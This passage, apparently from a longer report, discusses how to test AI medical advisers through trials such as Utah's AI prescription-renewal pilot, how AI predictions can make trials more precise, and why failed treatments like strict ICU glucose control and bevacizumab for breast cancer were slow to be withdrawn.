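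The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each agreement a "controlled test". The pilot limits what the AI may do, but it has no control group. The state could add one by randomly assigning people who request a renewal to the AI system or the usual route, then comparing hospital visits and days without medicine. If 2 percent of patients normally went to the hospital within three months, detecting a rise to 2.5 percent would again take about 13,800 people per group.

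The most friction has been over who decides. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterward, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists oversaw the renewals, none of them a doctor. The state's licensing division must also approve each pilot, and the AI office now consults outside clinicians and a working group from the medical board.

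The newer pilots have a clearer stopping rule. A company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent decisions and returns every case to human review.

In August 2026, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, and an independent review had begun. The pilot's initial 12-month term ran to October, and any extension needs the office's approval. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that the program also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems had signed on. In a status note written about three months after launch, the state reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

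The safeguards may also be weakening. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, whereas the original agreement required review of every case for 1,000 patients. One of its founders also said that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. The 91 percent figure applies to the system before any such change. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns that companies may be able to alter a system after approval with less scrutiny than it first received.

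### When the adviser changes during the trial

An AI system can be out of date before a trial of it ends. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. The main result came more than three years after the last woman enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues regard their result as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer models are likely to be better.

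An intervention can still be tested if the AI system that recommended it changes. The pneumonia drug's effect on deaths is the same even if a later version withdraws the recommendation. In a trial of the adviser itself, researchers could freeze the version until the trial ends, but this would delay improvements. They could instead test the adviser together with its updates, under written rules for when the company may change it. The result would then be an average over several versions and could hide one that was dangerous.

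A third approach tests only what an update changed. Suppose a new version gives different advice for 5 percent of patients, and in those patients it raises the death rate from 2 to 3 percent. Across all patients, the rate rises only from 2 to 2.05 percent, and a trial that randomized everyone would need about 1.2 million people per group to detect it. If the system runs both versions on each case and randomizes only when they disagree, the trial needs about 3,800 people per group. Finding them would require running both versions on about 153,000 cases, but that costs little with software.

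### When the advice is different for everyone

A trial can test personal advice even if no two patients receive the same recommendation. Those differences would be a problem for a trial of one intervention, but a trial of the adviser compares people who have access to it with people who don't, whatever it tells each of them. The officers in Kenya received different comments on every patient, and the trial could still measure the average effect.

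A trial can find no average difference even when the AI helps some patients and harms others. This would happen if the AI prevented 5 deaths per 1,000 in one half of the patients and caused 5 per 1,000 in the other half. The protocol should name a few important groups in advance, such as people whom the AI tells to stop a medicine, and include enough people in each to estimate the AI's effect on that group separately. Randomizing only the cases in which the AI and the doctor disagree also helps, since the AI could change treatment only in those cases.

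For a stable problem such as poor sleep, one person can run a small trial alone. If an AI system recommends a new bedtime routine, the person could divide ten weeks into five pairs and flip a coin to decide which week of each pair uses the routine. If the routine made no difference, the chance that it would do better in all five pairs would be 1 in 32. Such a trial works only when the effect appears quickly and fades when the person stops, so it can't show whether the routine prevents heart attacks.

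### Using AI to make trials smaller

AI predictions can make a trial's result more precise without replacing any of its participants. People's outcomes vary for many reasons besides the treatment, and chance can put more of the healthier people in one group. If a model predicts each person's outcome from information collected before the trial, analysts can subtract the predictions and compare what remains. With equal groups, the calculation is:

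Effect = average of (outcome − prediction) with the treatment − the same average without it

The predictions don't have to be right. If the model overestimates everyone's blood pressure by 20 points, the error cancels out when the two groups are compared. If its errors vary from person to person, randomization balances them between the groups on average. But each person's prediction must not depend on their assigned group, or the errors could differ between the groups and bias the result.

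Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tried this on an experiment in which researchers made a random selection of scientific papers free to read and then counted citations. They gave a small, older language model, GPT-4o mini, pairs of abstracts and asked which paper would be cited more, along with ten other questions, such as which was more creative. Each paper's score was the number of times the model picked it. They used pairs because direct questions had worked badly. In a study of people arrested on drug charges, the model had predicted that none would reoffend.

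The analysis then used the scores like any other information about the papers. In one setting, they improved precision as much as adding nearly 50 percent more papers would have. The queries for all 1,248 papers cost $70.

A gain of that size would be valuable in medicine. Suppose a trial of a blood pressure drug has 400 people whose readings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the estimated effect is 2.0 points. If predictions explain a third of the variation, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, the same as in a trial of 600 people without predictions.

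Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, add a safeguard against useless predictions. Their method, CALM, is for trials with information that ordinary statistics can't easily use, such as written answers. It takes the model's prediction for each person and subtracts the average prediction for people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age. What remains reflects what the model learned from the person's own words. CALM then multiplies this by a weight:

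Weight = covariance of predictions and outcomes ÷ variance of predictions

If the predictions contain no information about the outcomes, the covariance is 0, and so is the weight. Ruan and colleagues prove that in large samples the method stays accurate even when the predictions are biased. When they reanalyzed a trial of phone apps for depression, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than the standard methods. It also found subgroup effects that those methods missed, though such findings need confirmation because searching many subgroups will turn up some by chance.

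These methods use predictions to make a comparison between real groups more precise. That is much safer than shrinking the comparison group and substituting a model's forecasts, which Koyun advises against.

They help least with rare harms. In the pneumonia example, suppose a model correctly identified half the patients as having a 3.5 percent risk of death and the other half as having a 0.5 percent risk. That forecast would be useful to a doctor, but it would explain only about 1 percent of the variation in who dies. It would reduce the 13,800 participants needed in each group by about 160. For deaths, lowering the cost per participant is likely to save more, for example by randomizing through the records system, as in Kenya, and by collecting outcomes from records that hospitals already keep.

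## Withdrawing an intervention that fails

A trial that shows an intervention is useless or harmful protects patients only if people then stop using the intervention. Stopping such a practice is called de-implementation, and it is often slow. American intensive care units barely changed how they managed blood sugar after a large trial found that strict control increased deaths. Cancer doctors moved faster with bevacizumab, cutting its use for breast cancer by more than half before the regulator withdrew approval for that use. An organization that adopts an AI recommendation early needs to arrange in advance how it would stop.

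### Support for claims that trials have contradicted

In 1993 two observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E had about 40 percent less cardiovascular disease. In 2000 a large randomized trial, HOPE, found no benefit, and a 2004 analysis of pooled trials linked high doses to slightly more deaths. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies and classified each article's position on vitamin E.

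| Year of the citing article | Favorable | Equivocal | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

These figures probably overstate support for vitamin E, because authors tend to cite studies they agree with. In a separate sample of 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE, only six favored the vitamin.

Some authors ignored the contrary evidence, and others disputed it. In 2006, a decade after trials found that beta-carotene did not prevent cancer, 10 of 16 articles citing an influential early review still favored beta-carotene, and nine of those 10 did not mention the trials. Defenders of vitamin E objected that the trials had used the wrong form or dose, enrolled patients whose disease was too advanced, or ended too soon. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that some of these objections may be valid, but defenders can raise such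 objections to almost any trial.

Articles in specialist journals were also much more likely to favor vitamin E (96 of 140, or 69 percent) than those in general medical journals (5 of 25, or 20 percent). An AI system that searches mainly specialist literature could therefore overrate a failed treatment.

### Blood sugar control in intensive care

Doctors' practice is a better test than published articles. Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001 a trial at a single hospital found that using insulin to keep surgical patients' blood sugar near normal reduced deaths. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) reports the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, which compared a target of 81 to 108 milligrams per deciliter with a target of 180 or less.

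| | Strict control | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 90 days | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |
| Severe low blood sugar | 206 of 3,016 (6.8%) | 15 of 3,014 (0.5%) |

The difference in deaths is one for every 38 patients under strict control.

*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the first trial, 17.2 percent of patients had tightly controlled blood sugar on their first day. That share then rose by a relative 1.7 percent each quarter, which would have brought it to about 28 percent by the time NICE-SUGAR was published, and it did not fall afterward.

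Doctors did respond to the trial to some extent, since the share of patients with low blood sugar dropped immediately by 22 percent. The measure is also crude, because some patients have normal blood sugar without any insulin and a first-day reading would miss changes in treatment later in the stay. Even so, doctors responded more to the small trial that favored strict control than to the large one that found harm.

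Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR*, found that units there had little to undo, since none of the 49 studied had adopted strict control before the trial. Average first-day blood sugar rose only from 143 to 145 afterward. A commentary on the American study, quoted in ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015), recommends adopting new practices gradually and waiting for several good studies where possible.

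### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant a drug for a serious disease accelerated approval based on a surrogate outcome, but the manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in further trials. In February 2008 it granted this approval to bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, for breast cancer that had spread. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, report that the approval relied on one trial of 722 women. Adding the drug to chemotherapy lengthened the median time before the cancer progressed by 5.5 months but did not significantly lengthen survival. The FDA's advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval.

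Two confirmatory trials then found delays of only 0.9 to 2.9 months and, again, no survival benefit. In the pooled results, 37 percent of women on the drug had a severe adverse event, compared with 23 percent on chemotherapy alone. The FDA memo *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) suggests that the first trial may have exaggerated the benefit because it stopped after 65 percent of the planned events.

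The advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal in July 2010. Genentech, the manufacturer, requested a hearing, and the FDA withdrew the approval in November 2011. The law allowed the agency to do so because the approval was conditional. The FDA had also named the two confirmatory trials at the time of approval. Both were already under way, so Genentech did not have to recruit patients who could get the drug from their doctors.

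Analysts expected the withdrawal to cost Genentech nearly $1 billion in sales. About 450 people and groups wrote to the FDA, most of them asking it to keep the approval, and women who had done well on the drug testified that it had saved them. One cancer survivor described women who had suffered severe bleeding and said that "those people don't come to testify". The FDA conceded that the drug might help some women, but nobody could identify them in advance, so any who would benefit risked losing it. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes this as the only case in which the FDA had to force such a withdrawal for lack of efficacy, and reports that it had a lasting effect on the agency's thinking.

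Doctors could still prescribe bevacizumab for breast cancer after the FDA's decision, because the drug stayed on the market for other cancers. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reports that Medicare continued to pay for it, at about $88,000 a year per patient. Yet in a study of 122 cancer practices, use for breast cancer fell by 37 percent between May and November 2010, and by 63 percent by the time of the formal withdrawal. Most of the change came from doctors and patients who acted before the FDA finished.

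### How often conditional approvals fail

Two recent counts show what usually happens to accelerated approvals. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers every kind of drug, while *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers only cancer drugs. Some approvals appear in both counts, and a drug approved for two diseases counts as two approvals.

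| Approvals | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Undecided | Withdrawn, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 1992–2024 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) | 19% |
| Cancer drugs, 1992–2022 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) | 23% |

The last column is the better guide to failure, because the 13 and 19 percent figures count every undecided drug as a success. But full approval does not always mean that patients live longer or feel better. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer approvals with at least five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 percent to full approval, but only 43 percent had shown improved survival or quality of life.

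Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was running at the time of approval and 7.3 years when it was not. The comparison is rough because there were only 31 withdrawals, but it supports a change Congress made in 2022. The FDA can now require the trial to be under way before approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawal (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026).

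Early access can still be worthwhile. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 178,708 Medicare patients received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. Seventeen percent took them for uses that later lost approval. Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals produced 68 percent of the gain.

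### Why failed practices persist

Habit is one reason failed interventions persist, and it is strongest when stopping brings no visible benefit. *Keep calm and stop what you're doing*, a conference report on intensive care, lists features that make doctors less likely to change, including a lack of rapid improvement and a conflict with their own experience. Both apply to strict blood sugar control. In a unit with 200 patients like those in NICE-SUGAR, strict control would lead to about 55 deaths instead of 50, a difference that staff could not tell from chance.

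Institutions can turn a habit into a rule. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009) criticizes national organizations for repeatedly basing quality measures on promising practices that later studies overturned. A hospital that stops such a practice before the measure changes will score worse on it.

Income may also discourage withdrawal. After the FDA hearing, a panel that writes influential cancer guidelines voted 24 to 0, with one abstention, to keep recommending bevacizumab with one type of chemotherapy. Nine of its 27 members received financial support from Genentech, though Vitry and colleagues say that nobody knows whether this affected the vote. Patients' expectations also discourage withdrawal, because a doctor who stops a drug that a patient credits with her survival seems to be taking away a cure.

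People who resist withdrawing an intervention sometimes have good reason. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that use of the lymphoma drug romidepsin fell after a failed trial but did not reach zero. The trial had included several types of lymphoma, and there was some evidence that the drug worked in certain ones. Withdrawal should therefore allow narrower uses that have their own evidence, but a doctor's hunch that their own patients are different is not enough.

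### The cost of stopping slowly

In the earlier lives-saved example, a harmful treatment killed 3,000 people a year. If its use shrinks at a steady rate after a trial exposes the harm, then:

Deaths after the trial = deaths per year at full use ÷ yearly rate of decline

Bevacizumab's use fell by 63 percent in about 18 months, a yearly rate of −ln(0.37) ÷ 1.5, or 0.66. *Keep calm and stop what you're doing* reports unpublished research on a slower decline, in which routine chest X-rays in intensive care fell by 3 percent a quarter after a guideline discouraged them. If that means 3 percent of the remaining use, the yearly rate is 0.12.

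| How use ends | Further deaths after the trial |
|---|---|
| Everyone stops after one day | 8 |
| Everyone stops after six months | 1,500 |
| Use falls as fast as bevacizumab's did | 4,500 |
| Use falls as slowly as that of routine chest X-rays | 24,600 |
| Use does not fall, as with strict blood sugar control | 3,000 every year |

Much of the value of adopting an intervention early comes from being able to stop it, so anyone relying on that should first ask which row of the table is realistic.

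### What AI advice leaves behind

A company can change its model's answer in a day, which would put new advice in the first row. The effects of the old advice may last much longer. A patient can stop taking a pill, but a surgeon cannot put back an organ once it has been removed, and removing an implant carries its own risks.

Skills and services are also hard to restore. Suppose a health service adopts AI-supported mammography and uses the 44 percent saving in reading work to train fewer radiologists. If the system fails, the service can switch it off at once, but replacing the radiologists it didn't train will take years. A school that closes its tutoring program because an AI system recommends an app faces the same problem. An organization can limit this risk by keeping the old service running at a reduced scale, and should include the expense in the cost of adoption.

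People also copy a system's old advice into leaflets, websites and hospital protocols, and developers may later train new models on those pages. The vitamin E articles show how long authors can keep repeating a claim after the evidence contradicts it, even when they could easily have looked up the trials.

### Measures that keep adoption reversible

A recommendation with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it on the basis of new evidence, whereas a practice usually continues until someone proves that it fails. The date should fall soon after the confirmatory trial is due to report. Expiry dates don't work if nobody acts when they pass. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation had missed their trial deadlines. A missed deadline is itself a warning, because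 *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their trials soonest. But strict expiry can remove an intervention that works. Nine of the 31 cancer withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues studied were due to a lack of confirmatory data, and some of those drugs may have been effective.

Keeping a randomly chosen comparison group on usual care lets an organization continue looking for harm after most people have adopted the intervention. If a million people are eligible and 50,000 stay on usual care, the organization would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 2 to about 2.2 percent. But if the intervention prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 people, withholding it from the comparison group results in 100 more deaths over the same period, so the group should shrink or end once the benefit is clear.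 The comparison also becomes less sensitive when people in the group get the same advice elsewhere. If half of them follow it, deaths would have to rise to about 2.4 percent for the organization to have the same chance of detecting the harm.

An institution can warn people later if it records who received which advice and from which version of the system. The records also need to include what people did, because an institution can be badly wrong about its own practice. Kaukonen and colleagues cite a German study in which 65 percent of intensive care units thought they practiced strict blood sugar control for patients with sepsis, but only 6 percent of the patients were in the strict range.

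A preset trigger is a result, chosen in advance, that will end the intervention. According to the FDA's memo, bevacizumab's approval depended on longer survival or on a delay in progression "of a similar magnitude" to the first trial's. That wording left room for dispute, because both confirmatory trials found a statistically significant but much shorter delay. A minimum of three months, for instance, would have been clearer, but one of the results was 2.9 months, so even a numerical trigger can produce a close call that someone will want to reopen. A trigger based on a surrogate may never be met, and one based on extra heartbeats would not have been met in CAST.

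Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the intervention from being used once the trigger is met. The FDA could remove breast cancer from bevacizumab's label, but it could not stop Medicare from paying for the drug or doctors from prescribing it. Regulators can also give up authority too early. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* quotes a researcher who warns that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts a conditional approval to a regular one. When an AI recommendation fails, the AI company can change the model's answer, but a hospital may also have to rewrite its protocols and an insurer may have to stop paying. The adoption plan should name a person in each organization who will make these changes.
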